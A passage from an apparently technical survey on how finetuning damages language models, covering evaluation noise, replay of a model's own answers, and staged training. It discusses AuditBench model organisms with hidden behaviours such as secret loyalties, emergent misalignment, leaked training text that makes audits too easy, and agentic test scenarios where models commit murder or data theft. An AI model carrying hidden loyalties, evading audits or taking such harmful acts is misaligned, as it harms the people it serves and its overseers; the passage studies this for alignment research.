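The training caused both missing answers and a loss of accuracy. Dividing each score by the share of questions answered hides the loss of accuracy, because it gives about 71% for both models. The trained model's 71% came from an easier set of questions, since those it left unfinished were also harder for the original model. On the questions that the trained model did answer, the original model scored higher. This result comes from a single training run, so the exact size of each effect is uncertain.

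The length limit was not the main cause of the missing answers. De la Fuente and Conmy allowed 20,000 tokens, then calculated what each model would have scored under lower limits. The original model's score kept rising towards the limit, but the trained models' scores levelled off long before it, because any answers they gave came early. A much lower limit would have cut off the original model's normal reasoning, making the damage look smaller. A lenient marking program can also distort the result by counting a stray letter near the end of an unfinished response as the answer.

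A fair report needs three numbers for each model: the score with missing answers counted as wrong, the share of questions answered, and the accuracy on questions that both models answered. A later section discusses whether a low score means the model has lost an ability or only stopped using it.

### Damage that ordinary benchmarks miss

Reading a sample of outputs can reveal faults that no standard test covers. In *your model organisms might be fried*, the Arcadia team examined three collections of finetuned models. The models in Open Character Training play characters such as a poet or a mathematician. AuditBench contains model organisms with hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalties, that researchers try to uncover. The emergent misalignment models were finetuned on narrowly harmful data and then misbehaved more broadly.

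The team ran MMLU, IFEval and a test of needless refusals, and added two less common measures, perplexity and preference coherence. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Preference coherence measures how consistently a model chooses between pairs of outcomes, on a scale from 0 to 1.

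Most of the models kept nearly all of their MMLU score, but they became worse at following instructions, their perplexity rose, and almost all of them became less coherent in their preferences. None came close to matching its starting model on the whole set of tests.

Two further symptoms showed up only in the outputs:

- **Broken reasoning.** One AuditBench organism, built on Qwen3-14B to defer to users, had used its reasoning section correctly every time before finetuning. Afterwards it did so only 56% of the time. Sometimes it left out the markers that enclose the reasoning, and sometimes it filled the section with junk tokens, such as "nc" or an unrelated Russian or Chinese word. When the researchers forced it to open a reasoning section, it still seemed able to reason.
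- **Leaked training text.** The mentions of a fictional AI system in about 15% of completions, described in the previous section, came from the organisms' training documents. In a sample of 300 such leaks, 41% had nothing to do with the prompt, which implies that about 6% of all outputs contained an irrelevant leak. Given only the words "Imagine a world", one organism began to discuss the fictional system's opaque answers.

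Commenters disputed how much of this was damage. An AuditBench developer said the team had trained its Qwen models without reasoning, in a format with no reasoning markers, which probably caused the broken reasoning. The team's main results came from Llama models. Another commenter thought that perplexity was a poor measure for chat models and that the MMLU losses were very small. The same commenter added that a model trained to be poetic can be expected to follow precise instructions less well.

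These objections weaken the general claim that the organisms are "fried", but they do not explain the leaks. A group of independent researchers commented that they had found similar leaks in many other public model organisms. They had also built a tool that searches for such text, and an auditor using it detected the planted behaviour in 73% of AuditBench cases on average. Leaked text therefore makes an auditing test too easy, even when the model's benchmark scores are normal.

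### How much of a difference is noise

A benchmark is a sample of possible questions, so its score has a sampling error. If a model answers a share p of N questions correctly, the standard error of the score is

√(p(1 − p)/N)

For a model that scores 70% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, the standard error is √(0.21/198) = 0.033, or about 3.3 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on each side, from roughly 64% to 76%. For the difference between two separately measured models, the standard error is √2 times as large, or 4.6 points, so a drop of less than about nine points could easily be noise.

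Ability scores also vary between sessions, as behaviour scores do. The untrained Qwen3.5-4B scored between 72.7% and 74.2% on GPQA Diamond in one of de la Fuente and Conmy's sets of measurements and 69.2% in another, a gap of up to five points.

#### Paired comparison

The nine-point threshold is too pessimistic, because both models answer the same questions. A question that is hard for one is usually hard for the other, and this shared difficulty cancels when the researcher subtracts the scores question by question. The variance of the difference is

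Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

where A and B are the two models' marks on a question. The last term is large when the models tend to succeed and fail together, as a model and its finetuned version usually do. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparison generally, since it gives a more sensitive test at no extra cost.

For right-or-wrong questions, the paired error depends only on the questions whose result changed. If a share f went from right to wrong and a share g from wrong to right, the standard error of the drop is

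√((f + g − (f − g)²)/N)

Suppose a model falls from 70% to 65% on the 198 questions, losing f = 10% of them and gaining g = 5%. The unpaired standard error is 4.7 points, about as large as the drop itself. The paired error, calculated from the counts in the question-by-question table, is 2.7 points, which makes the drop stronger evidence of a real loss but still not conclusive. If the model had lost 6% of the questions and gained 1%, the paired error would be 1.8 points, and the same five-point drop would be hard to attribute to chance.

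#### More answers, more questions, more training runs

Part of the remaining error comes from randomness in the model's answers, since it may solve a question on one attempt and fail it on the next. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends sampling several answers to each question and averaging their scores. It advises against lowering the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are, just to reduce the variance.

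Averaging several answers to each question is especially useful in a paired comparison, because pairing has already removed most of the variation in difficulty. Suppose each model's marks have a variance of 0.21, of which 0.10 comes from randomness in the answers and 0.11 from differences between questions, and that nearly all of the 0.11 is common to both models. With one answer per question, the standard error of the difference is 4.6 points unpaired and 3.3 paired. With four answers per question, the paired error falls to 1.9.

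Repeated answers do not count as new questions. Treating five answers to each of 198 questions as 990 separate results would give a standard error of 1.5 points for a single model's score under the simple formula. With the same invented variances, the true figure is 2.6 points. Averaging the answers to each question first, or treating all the answers to one question as a cluster, corrects the error. Similar mistakes seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites Messing (2026), who found that the standard errors from typical evaluation procedures are 40% to 60% too small. The true errors would then be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large as the reported ones.

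Detecting small losses takes more questions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop d at the usual 5% significance level, a paired comparison needs about

N = 7.84v/d²

questions, where v is the variance of the difference on one question. With v = 0.15, close to the value in the first paired example, a five-point drop takes about 470 questions and a three-point drop about 1,300. GPQA Diamond alone can reliably detect only drops of nearly eight points, unless the researcher reduces v by sampling several answers.

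None of this accounts for variation between training runs. Testing one finetuned model precisely gives a good estimate of the damage to that model, but a run with a different random seed might have done more or less harm. Comparing routes therefore requires several training runs for each. Suppose scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, close to the spread de la Fuente and Conmy reported for one of their methods. With three runs per route, the standard error of the difference between two routes' mean scores is then 2.0 points. Because three runs also give only a rough estimate of the spread, the difference would have to reach nearly six points to be significant at the 5% level.

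## Training in one run

One-run training uses either only examples of the behaviour (the plain form) or a mix of those and ordinary examples, added as replay (the mixed form). In the mixed form, the trainer shuffles all the examples together before training starts. If replay makes up 23% of the examples, an average batch of 32 contains about seven of them, so nearly every training step uses both kinds of data.

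Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, write the loss of a mixed run as

L = (1 − p)L_new + pL_replay

where p is the share of replay, L_new is the loss on the new data and L_replay is the loss on the replay text. Setting p to zero gives the plain form.

### How replay gradients hold general ability in place

If the starting model wrote the replay answers itself, replay has almost no effect until the model begins to drift. Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026), in *InstructReplay*, derive this for a replay loss that compares the trained model's next-token probabilities with those of the starting model. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they are equal. Its gradient with respect to the model's raw score for a token is

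p_θ − p₀

where p_θ is the trained model's probability for that token and p₀ is the starting model's.

Suppose the starting model gives the token "four" a probability of 0.6 at some point in a replay answer. At first p_θ is also 0.6, so the gradient is zero. The gradient grows in size as p_θ moves away from 0.6. If the behaviour examples push p_θ down to 0.4, the gradient becomes −0.2 and the next step raises the score for "four" again.

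Ordinary SFT on saved answers gives the same correction on average, with more noise. Of the answers sampled from the starting model, 60% have "four" at this point and give a gradient of 0.4 − 1 = −0.6. The other 40% have a different token there and give a gradient of 0.4, so the average is again −0.2.

The balance changes if another model wrote the replay answers. If that model uses "four" 90% of the time, SFT on its answers has an average gradient of 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3 even before the behaviour examples have changed anything. The replay is then a further finetuning task, and it moves the model being trained away from its starting point.

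Replay corrects the model only on the texts in the replay set, and it protects other abilities only because they depend on the same weights. A toy model with two weights, u and v, both starting at zero, shows how this can work. The model shows the new behaviour when u + v = 1 and loses general ability if v moves. Training on the behaviour alone pushes both weights equally and stops at u = v = ½, which damages the ability. Adding a replay loss of ½λv², for any positive λ, penalises changes in v, so training ends at u = 1 and v = 0, with the behaviour fully learned and the ability intact.

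This works only because the toy model has a spare weight. With v alone, training ends at v = 1/(1 + λ), and more replay means less learning. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found a similar limit in small models trained first on English and then on Spanish. With replay, a model that had little English training for its size learned Spanish and kept its English. A six-million-weight model that had already seen 17,000 tokens per weight could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English.

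### The mixed-replay experiment

De la Fuente and Conmy tried both forms on Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion weights. They took the behaviour from an alignment experiment by Li and colleagues, who had taught the same model to approach questions from a philosophy of impermanence. The behaviour data were 9,963 examples of Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, reasoning and answering from that outlook. Li and colleagues reported no ability tests. De la Fuente and Conmy ran GPQA Diamond on the published model, which scored 0.46, compared with 0.70 for the original Qwen3-32B.

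Before finetuning, Qwen generated the replay data by answering 2,956 generic instructions unrelated to the philosophy, with its usual long reasoning. These answers made up 23% of the 12,919 training examples.

The harmful-act rate is the mean of the rates in two scenarios, murder and data theft, with 300 trials each. In both, the model works as an agent on a task and has an opportunity to do harm. The murder trials were split across three versions with different goals. The philosophy is meant to make a model less concerned with its own survival and interests, so a lower rate means that training instilled it more strongly.

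| Training of Qwen3-32B | GPQA | Harmful-act rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.40–0.46 |
| Behaviour data alone | 0.480 | 0.018–0.027 |
| Behaviour data mixed with Qwen's own answers | 0.687 | 0.040 |
| Behaviour data first, Qwen's own answers afterwards | 0.712 | 0.410 |
| Behaviour data mixed with Claude Sonnet's answers | 0.389 | 0.010 |
| Full finetuning, behaviour data alone | 0.505 | 0.013 |
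| Full finetuning, mixed with Qwen's own answers | 0.652 | 0.048 |

All the trained models except the last two used LoRA adapters. Behaviour data alone cost 22 points on GPQA, and mixing in replay won back 20.7 of them, a share of

(0.687 − 0.480)/(0.70 − 0.480) = 94%

The mixed score is an average over three training seeds, with a spread of 0.025. Varying the score by that much in either direction gives a recovered share between 83% and 105%, so "most of the loss" is a safer description than an exact percentage.

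The two forms installed the behaviour almost equally strongly. The murder rate was 0.054 with replay and 0.053 without it, while data theft rose from under 0.01 to 0.026. The mixed model's low rates of harmful acts are unlikely to mean that it was too damaged to carry them out, since its GPQA score was close to normal.

#### Adding the replay afterwards

Training on Qwen's own answers after the behaviour training, instead of during it, restored GPQA to 0.712, but the harmful-act rate rose back to 0.41, close to its level before any training. The later run lacks the behaviour examples that, in a mixed run, keep correcting any step that weakens the behaviour. The answers it trains on also come from a model that never had the outlook.

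De la Fuente and Conmy note that the later-replay model came from a separate, older line of runs, so it differs from the mixed model in more than the order of the data. They advise relying on the direction of the difference but not its size. Their paper also gives two murder rates for the later-replay model, 0.353 in a table and 0.48 in the text, but both are far above the mixed model's 0.054, so the discrepancy does not affect the conclusion.

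#### Replay written by another model

For the source control, de la Fuente and Conmy kept the 2,956 replay prompts and had Claude Sonnet write the answers, also with long reasoning. They predicted that this replay would not restore the GPQA score, and it did not. The model scored 38.9%, lower than with no replay, and gave a readable answer to only 52.5% of the questions. The matching run with Qwen's answers scored 71.7% and answered 99.0%. Both models had harmful-act rates of 1.5% or less.

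This control also shows that the extra steps and variety of prompts alone don't explain the main result. Adding replay lengthens training from about 312 steps to about 404. The Sonnet run had the same prompts and the same number of examples but did worse. It was a single run with one outside model, though, so other writers might do less harm.

Ordinary instruction data did not help much either. When de la Fuente and Conmy added a reconstruction of the instruction examples that Li and colleagues had used, the GPQA score reached only 0.510. Those examples contained no written-out reasoning, which may be why they did not preserve the long reasoning that GPQA requires. Leaving the model's reasoning mode on for answers without reasoning can also teach it to produce an empty reasoning section, which lowered both the GPQA score and the strength of the behaviour.

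#### Full finetuning

Replay also helped under full finetuning. GPQA rose from 0.505 to 0.652, which recovers about 75% of the loss, and the harmful-act rate rose from 0.013 to 0.048. The standard error of the difference is about 4.9 points, so a gain of 14.7 points is unlikely to be due to the choice of questions. De la Fuente and Conmy trained only one seed of each version, so they could not tell how much the gain varies between runs, or whether replay really recovers less under full finetuning than with LoRA.

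### What one ability test on one model can establish

This result shows that one-run training can install this outlook in this model without the 22-point loss on hard science questions. One case isn't enough to estimate how often 23% replay will work for other models and behaviours.

GPQA also does not test most abilities, including the multilingual ones in which Thede and colleagues found hidden losses. De la Fuente and Conmy worry that replay on generic prompts might protect reasoning on generic prompts but leave it damaged on prompts that resemble the behaviour data. They did not test this possibility.

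Better training settings might also have prevented some of Qwen's 22-point loss, so the experiment doesn't show that replay was the only way to avoid it. The run without replay used a learning rate from Li and colleagues, who had not chosen it to preserve ability. Joshi and colleagues cut one small Llama model's loss of ability from 24.0 to 2.7 points without replay, just by changing the learning rate and batch size.

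### Replay on other models and other tests

Shi and colleagues ran a broader test than the Qwen experiment, although they taught facts rather than a behaviour. They finetuned three chat models of about three to four billion weights on 9,600 question-and-answer pairs, drawn from either engineering documents or biomedical articles. They measured the average drop in score across five benchmarks, counting any gain as zero.

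Without replay, the models lost 28.1 points on average. One model's score on the instruction-following test IFEval fell from 71% to 9%. Much of the damage came with a change in style. The training answers averaged about 30 tokens, and the models began to answer everything briefly. Typical responses to IFEval prompts shrank from 190 words to 20, and a request for a letter to a friend produced a single sentence. MMLU scores barely changed, because Shi and colleagues calculated them from the probabilities of the answer options, not from written answers.

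Adding 9,600 general instructions, each answered once by the starting model, cut the average loss to 2.4 points, and the models learned the new facts as well as before. The damage was different from Qwen's, since Qwen had trained on long answers and often failed to finish its own. Replaying the model's own answers greatly reduced both kinds of damage.

Shi and colleagues also varied what the replay contained. "Facts learned" is the percentage-point rise in the share of new questions answered correctly.

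| Material added to the new facts | Average loss of ability | Facts learned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1 | 15.2 |
| KL loss on the new factual answers themselves | 20.6 | 14.0 |
| Text the model wrote without any prompt | 9.2 | 15.6 |
| General instructions with the dataset's answers | 7.5 | 15.7 |
| The same instructions with the model's own answers, ordinary SFT | 3.1 | 15.0 |
| The same instructions with the model's own answers, KL loss | 2.4 | 15.5 |

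The amount learned hardly differed between these versions, so their losses in general ability can be compared. Replay protected the models best when it resembled the way people use them, with an instruction followed by a full answer. The choice between ordinary SFT and the KL loss mattered much less. The KL loss on the factual answers covered only about a tenth as many tokens as the replay did, which may partly explain its weakness. The replay prompts covered instruction following, academic questions, mathematics, coding and translation, which are largely the same areas the benchmarks test. It is still unknown whether the protection extends to abilities absent from the replay, such as handling long documents.

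#### Does the writer of the replay always matter?

Answers from the dataset were less effective than the model's own in this study, but they still prevented most of the loss, whereas Sonnet's answers had made Qwen worse than no replay. Marek and colleagues found in one experiment that replaying text the model didn't write can either reduce forgetting or increase it. They trained a Llama chat model with one billion weights to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, and used another developer's pretraining text as replay. The model forgot more than it did without replay when they used ordinary SFT on that text, but almost nothing when they used the KL loss. This is because the KL loss's gradient, p_θ − p₀, starts at zero whoever wrote the text, since the targets are the starting model's own probabilities.

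*Cortex* (2026) reports a result that fits this explanation less well. It trains new material into GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, using rehearsal questions. Replacing the model's own answers to these questions with those of Google's Gemini 3 Pro cut its MMLU score from 75.8% to 15.9%, even though the targets still came from GPT-OSS-20B. The success rate on the new material also fell, from 89.5% to 21.4%, so the outside answers disrupted the whole training, not just the protection of general ability. The model's own answers are safer with either loss.

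The model's own answers still need some checking. In *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained models on eight tasks in turn and replayed the latest model's answers to earlier tasks. The model lost 0.65 points on earlier tasks when they kept the best-scoring answers, 1.37 when they used the correct answers from the original datasets instead, and 3.47 when they kept the worst-scoring answers from the same pool. Shi and colleagues did no such filtering and still got good results, so removing plainly bad answers is probably enough.

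If a developer has published the original training data, a trainer can use that as well. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a version of the open model Nemotron 3 Super finetuned on a mix of new data, the model's own answers and part of its original instruction data.

### How much replay is needed

Estimates run from 1% to half of the training examples, partly because the studies measure different things. The low figure comes from Bethune and colleagues, who finetuned base models of 41 million to 1.3 billion weights on 12 kinds of text, with 0% to 5% of pretraining text mixed in. They measured forgetting by the rise in the loss on pretraining text, and fitted

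rise = A·D^β/((1 + Bp)N)^α + E

where D is the number of finetuning tokens, N is the number of weights, and A, B, E, α and β are constants for each kind of text. Because p appears only in the product (1 + Bp)N, replay reduces forgetting as much as making the model 1 + Bp times larger would. For scientific papers B is 544, so 1% replay is equivalent to a model 6.4 times the size and makes the main term about four times smaller. By the same calculation it becomes about 28 times smaller for a mathematics dataset that differs greatly from the pretraining text, but only about twice as small for Wikipedia.

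They conclude that 1% is enough as a rule of thumb, but the rule may not hold for a chat model that has to keep its reasoning ability. Their models had not yet learned to follow instructions, and predicting ordinary text is a much easier test than finishing a long solution to a GPQA question.

Chen and colleagues, whose models had seven to eight billion weights, found that 1% replay prevented much of the loss and that more replay helped further. In one model, performance on earlier tasks fell by 13.9 points without replay. Replaying the datasets' own answers reduced the drop to 4.3 points at 1% and 1.4 at 10%. Replaying the model's own best answers reduced it to 2.3 and 0.65 points, so 1% replay with these answers was nearly as effective as 10% with the datasets' answers.

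Too much replay can impair learning, especially if it replaces new data. *When to Review* (2026) varied the split between old and new text for TinyLlama, a small base model, while keeping the total fixed. With 20% old text, the model answered 49.6% of the old questions and 20.0% of the new ones correctly. With 50% old text, these scores fell to 21.8% and 13.8%. De la Fuente and Conmy avoided this problem by adding replay to the full set of behaviour examples, which made the run longer.

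The share of examples also doesn't fully measure how much replay influences training. In the main experiment of Shi and colleagues, replay made up half of the examples and, because its answers were much longer, about nine tenths of the answer tokens. But they averaged the loss within each answer and multiplied the replay part by 0.25, so replay carried only a fifth of the total weight. In a run that averages the loss over all tokens, long replay answers count for more than their number suggests. Shi and colleagues tried replay weights of 0, 0.25, 1 and 4 on two of their models, and 0.25 gave the best balance between learning and forgetting for both. At a weight of 4, Qwen3-4B forgot slightly less but learned a quarter less of the new material.

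None of these dose studies installed a behaviour like the philosophical outlook, and de la Fuente and Conmy tried only one replay share. For a chat model, making replay about 20% of the examples is a reasonable first choice, with one lower and one higher share to see how the trade-off curve moves. Replay adds a modest amount of compute. A trainer generates the answers once for each starting model and can reuse them for every behaviour. In the biomedical runs of Shi and colleagues, training with replay took at most 2.2 GPU-hours per model.

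## Training in successive stages

When a model is finetuned in stages, each new stage can lower its general ability, as any finetuning can. A new stage can also weaken what the model learned in an earlier stage. The trainer may then have to repeat the earlier stage, which risks further damage.

### How a later stage undoes an earlier one

The first stage ends at W + D₁, near a minimum of the loss on its own data, L₁. The slope of L₁ is close to zero there, so what matters is how sharply L₁ curves upwards. Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, approximate the effect of a second stage as

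rise in L₁ ≈ ½D₂ᵀH₁D₂ ≤ ½ρ‖D₂‖²

where D₂ is the second stage's change to the weights and ‖D₂‖ its length. H₁ is the matrix of second derivatives of L₁ at W + D₁, and ρ is its largest eigenvalue, the curvature in the steepest direction. The rise is limited by how far the second stage moves the weights and how sharply L₁ curves. Doubling the distance quadruples the limit. The second dataset doesn't have to contradict the first to do harm, since movement in a sharply curved direction is enough.

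The same approximation shows why the damage from two stages doesn't simply add up. If the starting model is near a minimum of the loss on general text, with second derivatives H₀, that loss rises by about

½D₁ᵀH₀D₁ + ½D₂ᵀH₀D₂ + D₁ᵀH₀D₂

The first two terms are the damage that each change would do alone. The last term can be positive or negative. It is negative if D₂ points partly back towards the starting model, in which case the second stage can repair some of the damage from the first.

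### The order of the tasks

In 2024, Ung and colleagues directly tested the effect of training order. They trained the seven-billion-weight Llama 2 base model on a safety task and an ability task, one after the other, in both orders. The safety tasks were recognising toxic statements, answering questions without relying on stereotypes, and responding gracefully to criticism. The ability tasks were school science and two sets of common-sense questions. Every dataset had 2,261 examples, every stage ran for 100 steps, and they ran each experiment with three random seeds.

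In all nine pairings, performance fell more on the safety task when it was trained first than on the ability task when that was trained first. The average drops were 17.9 and 3.8 percentage points, respectively. Training on stereotypes and then science cut accuracy on the stereotype questions by 43.5 points, to 54.6%. With the same data and number of steps, the reverse order lowered science accuracy by only one point and left the model at 97.7% on stereotypes.

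The averages also hid differences between groups of people. Ung and colleagues define biased forgetting as the drop in performance on questions about one group minus the drop on the whole task. In the most uneven case, accuracy at recognising toxic statements fell by 38 points overall but by 48 points for statements about Muslims.

Two of the three safety tasks ended in more sharply curved minima than the ability tasks, and curvature after the first stage explained 85% of the variation in later forgetting. That correlation is based on only six tasks, which also differed in format, so it doesn't establish that safety training is inherently fragile. A higher learning rate in the second stage increased forgetting, as the formula predicts. A short third stage on 5% of the safety data, about 113 examples, nearly restored the lost performance.

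Later studies keep the training order fixed and vary either how the model learns the first task or which weights the next stage trains. Either choice can matter even when the models score the same after the first stage.

### Three ways to hand over between stages

A first stage trained with LoRA leaves the frozen weights W and an adapter B₁A₁ (leaving out the factor α/r). The trainer can then

- continue training B₁ and A₁ on the new data,
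- fold the adapter in, which gives W + B₁A₁, and train a new adapter on those weights, or
- fold the adapter in and switch to full finetuning.

Apart from rounding, all three begin with the same model, but the next stage moves it by different amounts. If one step changes the two matrices by ΔB and ΔA, their product changes by about

B·ΔA + ΔB·A

so the size of each matrix scales the effect of a step in the other. The common optimiser Adam moves every trained number by a similar amount, however large the number already is. Suppose A and B are single numbers, A is 1, and each step adds 0.01 to both. The product then grows by about 0.01 if B is 0, as in a new adapter, by 0.02 if B is 1, and by 0.03 if B is 2. An adapter that has grown large in the first stage therefore moves the model further in the second, even at the same learning rate.

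### Repeated solutions and a fragile adapter

Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, found a case in which this choice determined whether a model kept its mathematical reasoning. The experiment concerns the common shortcut of training reasoning on a small set of worked solutions. Two published recipes, s1 and LIMO, use at most a thousand solutions. The model sees each solution 5 times in s1 and 15 times in LIMO.

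Sheikh trained rank-32 adapters on Qwen3.5-9B-Base, using correct solutions that the model had written itself. Each adapter received 140 updates of 32 examples, 4,480 in all, presented in one of three ways:

- The drilled model saw 579 solutions about eight times each.
- The once-trained model saw 4,480 solutions to different problems, once each.
- The fresh-solution model saw the same 579 problems as the drilled one, equally often, but almost always with a new solution.

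Sheikh then continued training the same adapter for each model on data that did not teach mathematics. The realistic version made one pass through 8,544 everyday instructions with human-written answers, at the first stage's learning rate. Two stress tests used three times that rate for only twenty updates, one on the same kind of instructions and one on puzzles paired with only their answers. Sheikh tested the models on 221 competition problems, with four attempts at each, and opened the reasoning section so that the model always reasoned before answering.

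| Accuracy, % | After first stage | After everyday instructions | After instruction stress test | After bare-answer stress test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 94.7 | 94.5 | 95.6 | 91.7 |
| Drilled | 95.4 | 86.0 | 59.3 | 22.5 |
| Once-trained | 94.6 | 94.8 | 94.7 | 94.8 |
| Fresh-solution | 94.6 | 95.0 | 94.9 | 94.2 |

Drilling alone left accuracy unchanged, and training the untrained model on everyday instructions lowered its accuracy by only 0.2 points. But when the drilled model was trained on the same instructions, it ended up 8.5 points below the untrained model that had received them. Measured from each model's own starting point, the drilled model lost 9.6 points more than the once-trained model (95% interval 6.9 to 12.4). The fresh-solution model was trained on just as few problems and lost nothing, so the cause was repeating the same texts.

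The result had the same direction in two more full runs, with a stronger model's solutions, in a 35-billion-weight model and in a model from another family, but its size varied. Across four sets of drilled solutions, the extra loss in the instruction stress test ranged from 12.6 to 61.1 points. The loss also depended on the number of repetitions. After about three passes, the nine-billion-weight model had lost at most about three points in either stress test, but both of the other models had already lost much more in one of them.

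#### What the choice of handover changed

Sheikh then merged the adapters into the weights and repeated some later stages with a new adapter or full finetuning. The table shows the drilled model's extra loss over the once-trained model, in percentage points.

| Later stage | Same adapter | New adapter | Full finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday instructions, constant learning rate | 9.6 | −0.2 | not run |
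| Everyday instructions, rate raised and then lowered | 9.2 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Instruction stress test | 36.2 | 9.4 | not informative |

A new adapter prevented the loss in the realistic stage, although Sheikh had predicted an extra loss of at least five points. The new-adapter runs used different software, but the drilled model still lost 6.7 points when its old adapter was trained further in that software, so the software doesn't explain the difference. Folding changed scores by no more than about a point, even though Sheikh stored the folded models in a 16-bit format that can round small changes away.

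Full finetuning was fairly safe at a low learning rate. At three times that rate, twenty updates lowered even the once-trained model's score from 95.0% to 50.0%. The fresh-solution model lost less, so the test can't isolate the effect of repetition.

The movement of the weights fits the formula for the adapter product. Drilling had made the B matrices about twice as large as in the once-trained model. Later updates to the same adapter moved the drilled model's weights 1.6 times as far as the once-trained model's, averaged over the weight matrices, excluding the output layer. With new adapters, the drilled model's weights moved at most 1.05 times as far.

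Distance can't be the whole explanation, however. In the stress test with new adapters, the two models moved about equally far, but the drilled one still lost 9.4 points more. The drilled weights themselves seem to be fragile, and continuing to train the old adapter makes the loss larger. Sheikh presents this explanation as consistent with the measurements but not proven, and the stress test with new adapters was run only once.

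De la Fuente and Conmy saw the same ranking for an installed behaviour. They gave Qwen3-32B the philosophical outlook described in the previous section and then trained it further on ordinary examples. Continuing to train the same adapter eroded the outlook more than folding it into the weights and training a new one, or switching to full finetuning at a low learning rate. Most of these curves also come from a single run.

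#### Detecting and repairing the damage

Accuracy at the end of the first stage doesn't predict which models will stay robust, since the drilled and once-trained models never differed by more than 1.8 points on mathematics. The size of the adapter's change to the weights is a better predictor. The weights changed by 2.0% to 2.8% of their norm in every model drilled for about eight passes, and by at most 1.2% in every model that stayed robust. Sheikh noticed this pattern only after seeing the results, and the thresholds may not apply to other models.

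The lost reasoning was suppressed rather than erased. After the instruction stress test, five updates on worked solutions to new problems closed 98% of the gap between the drilled and once-trained models. Twenty updates on reasoning about general prompts, with almost no mathematics, worked just as well. Prompting the model to keep thinking recovered less than half of the loss, so an ability may remain even when prompting doesn't restore it.

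Replaying data from the first stage also helped. In a gentler instruction stage of sixty updates, replacing 6.25% of each batch with the original solutions cut the extra loss from 13.1 points to 1.1. In the stress tests, replay removed 89% of the loss on instructions and 46% on bare answers.

These results all concern an ability the model already had. When Sheikh taught it to multiply five-digit numbers in base 7, which it could hardly do before, drilling mainly reduced how much it learned. The drilled model solved 37.9% of new problems, while the once-trained model solved 66.3%. The fresh-solution model lost the most points in a later instruction stage. The experiments used LoRA for the first stage, whereas s1 and LIMO use full finetuning, so the results don't show that models trained with the s1 or LIMO recipes are fragile.

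### One shared adapter or several separate ones

Perhaps a larger adapter would have room for a new skill without disturbing an old one. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *WeAct*, tested this on Qwen3-32B with three skills that a research assistant needs: planning, searching for evidence and writing up the answer. They trained the skills in three stages of 96 updates, in all six possible orders, and compared four arrangements:

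- one shared adapter of rank 32
- one shared adapter of rank 96, with as many trained numbers as three rank-32 adapters
- three rank-32 adapters, with the skills assigned to them at random for each training record
- three rank-32 adapters, one for each skill

The score was the share of tokens in a reference answer that the model predicted correctly, given the correct preceding text. The table shows how many percentage points each skill gained in its own stage and lost in later ones.

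| Arrangement | Planning: gained / lost | Search: gained / lost | Writing: gained / lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, rank 32 | 14.3 / 1.7 | 7.0 / 1.6 | 3.1 / 1.4 |
| Shared, rank 96 | 14.3 / 1.8 | 6.8 / 1.7 | 3.1 / 1.5 |
| Three, assigned at random | 13.4 / 1.3 | 6.2 / 1.0 | 2.6 / 1.1 |
| Three, one per skill | 14.2 / 0 | 6.8 / 0 | 3.1 / 0 |

Extra capacity did not help, as the rank-96 adapter lost 1.67 points on average, slightly more than the rank-32 one. Random assignment lost 1.12 points, because each adapter still held parts of all three skills and later stages kept changing it. These losses are small in points, but writing had gained so little that the rank-96 adapter lost 49.2% of its improvement in writing.

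The zeros in the last row follow from the design, since later stages never change a finished adapter. But the system must switch adapters as the task proceeds, so no single set of weights has all three skills. Each arrangement also had only one training seed.

Training in stages can weaken earlier skills even when the skills do not conflict. In a separate run that trained one adapter on all three skills together, the gradients for different skills mostly pointed in similar directions, so a small step for one should have helped the others. Shi, Yin and colleagues suggest that in staged training, a skill the model has already learned has a small gradient, and later updates raise its loss through curvature. The formula of Ung and colleagues describes the same mechanism.

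Separate adapters protect the skills from one another, but they can still lower general ability. With adapters of various ranks trained on the full data, the switching system scored 4.5% below the original model on the instruction-following test IFEval, while a single adapter trained on everything in one run scored 3.8% below. On MMLU-Pro, the switching system scored 1.6% above the original model and the single adapter scored 1.2% below.

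### Meeting the data earlier

Two models can look equal after one stage and diverge later, as the drilled adapter showed. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) found another example by changing when a model first sees the data for a skill. They pretrained small models with 135 million weights on about ten billion tokens of web text, trained them on texts about music, and then finetuned them on chemistry. For some models, they mixed between a quarter and all of the music texts into pretraining.

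The music stage ran until the loss on new music texts stopped improving, and by then the models predicted music almost equally well. After the chemistry stage, the more music a model had seen during pretraining, the better it still predicted music.

Those models had also trained on more music text in total, so Feng and colleagues ran a second test in which every model trained on each music text exactly once, either during pretraining or in the music stage. Moving texts into pretraining gave a higher loss right after the music stage but a lower loss after the chemistry stage. Splitting the texts between pretraining and the music stage gave the best final result.

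One possible explanation for why a little music in pretraining helps a model retain later music training comes from an analysis of a simple network made of two matrices multiplied together. The strength of each feature is a product uv, and the slope for each factor is proportional to the other factor, so if both are zero, training cannot change either. Without music in pretraining, the music-only features stay at zero, and the music stage can improve the network only by altering features that other subjects also use. Chemistry training later overwrites those features. A little music in pretraining starts the music-only features growing, and chemistry training does not change them because chemistry texts never activate them. Real language models are not linear, so this remains only a possible mechanism for them.

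The benefit of early exposure also appeared in models with one billion weights, and when instruction data replaced music or chemistry. Adding 1% web text to the second stage improved retention further in the small models, though less clearly in the larger ones. All the results are losses on text, not scores on tasks, and it is unclear how large the effect would be in a modern chat model.

### A document stage before the behaviour stage

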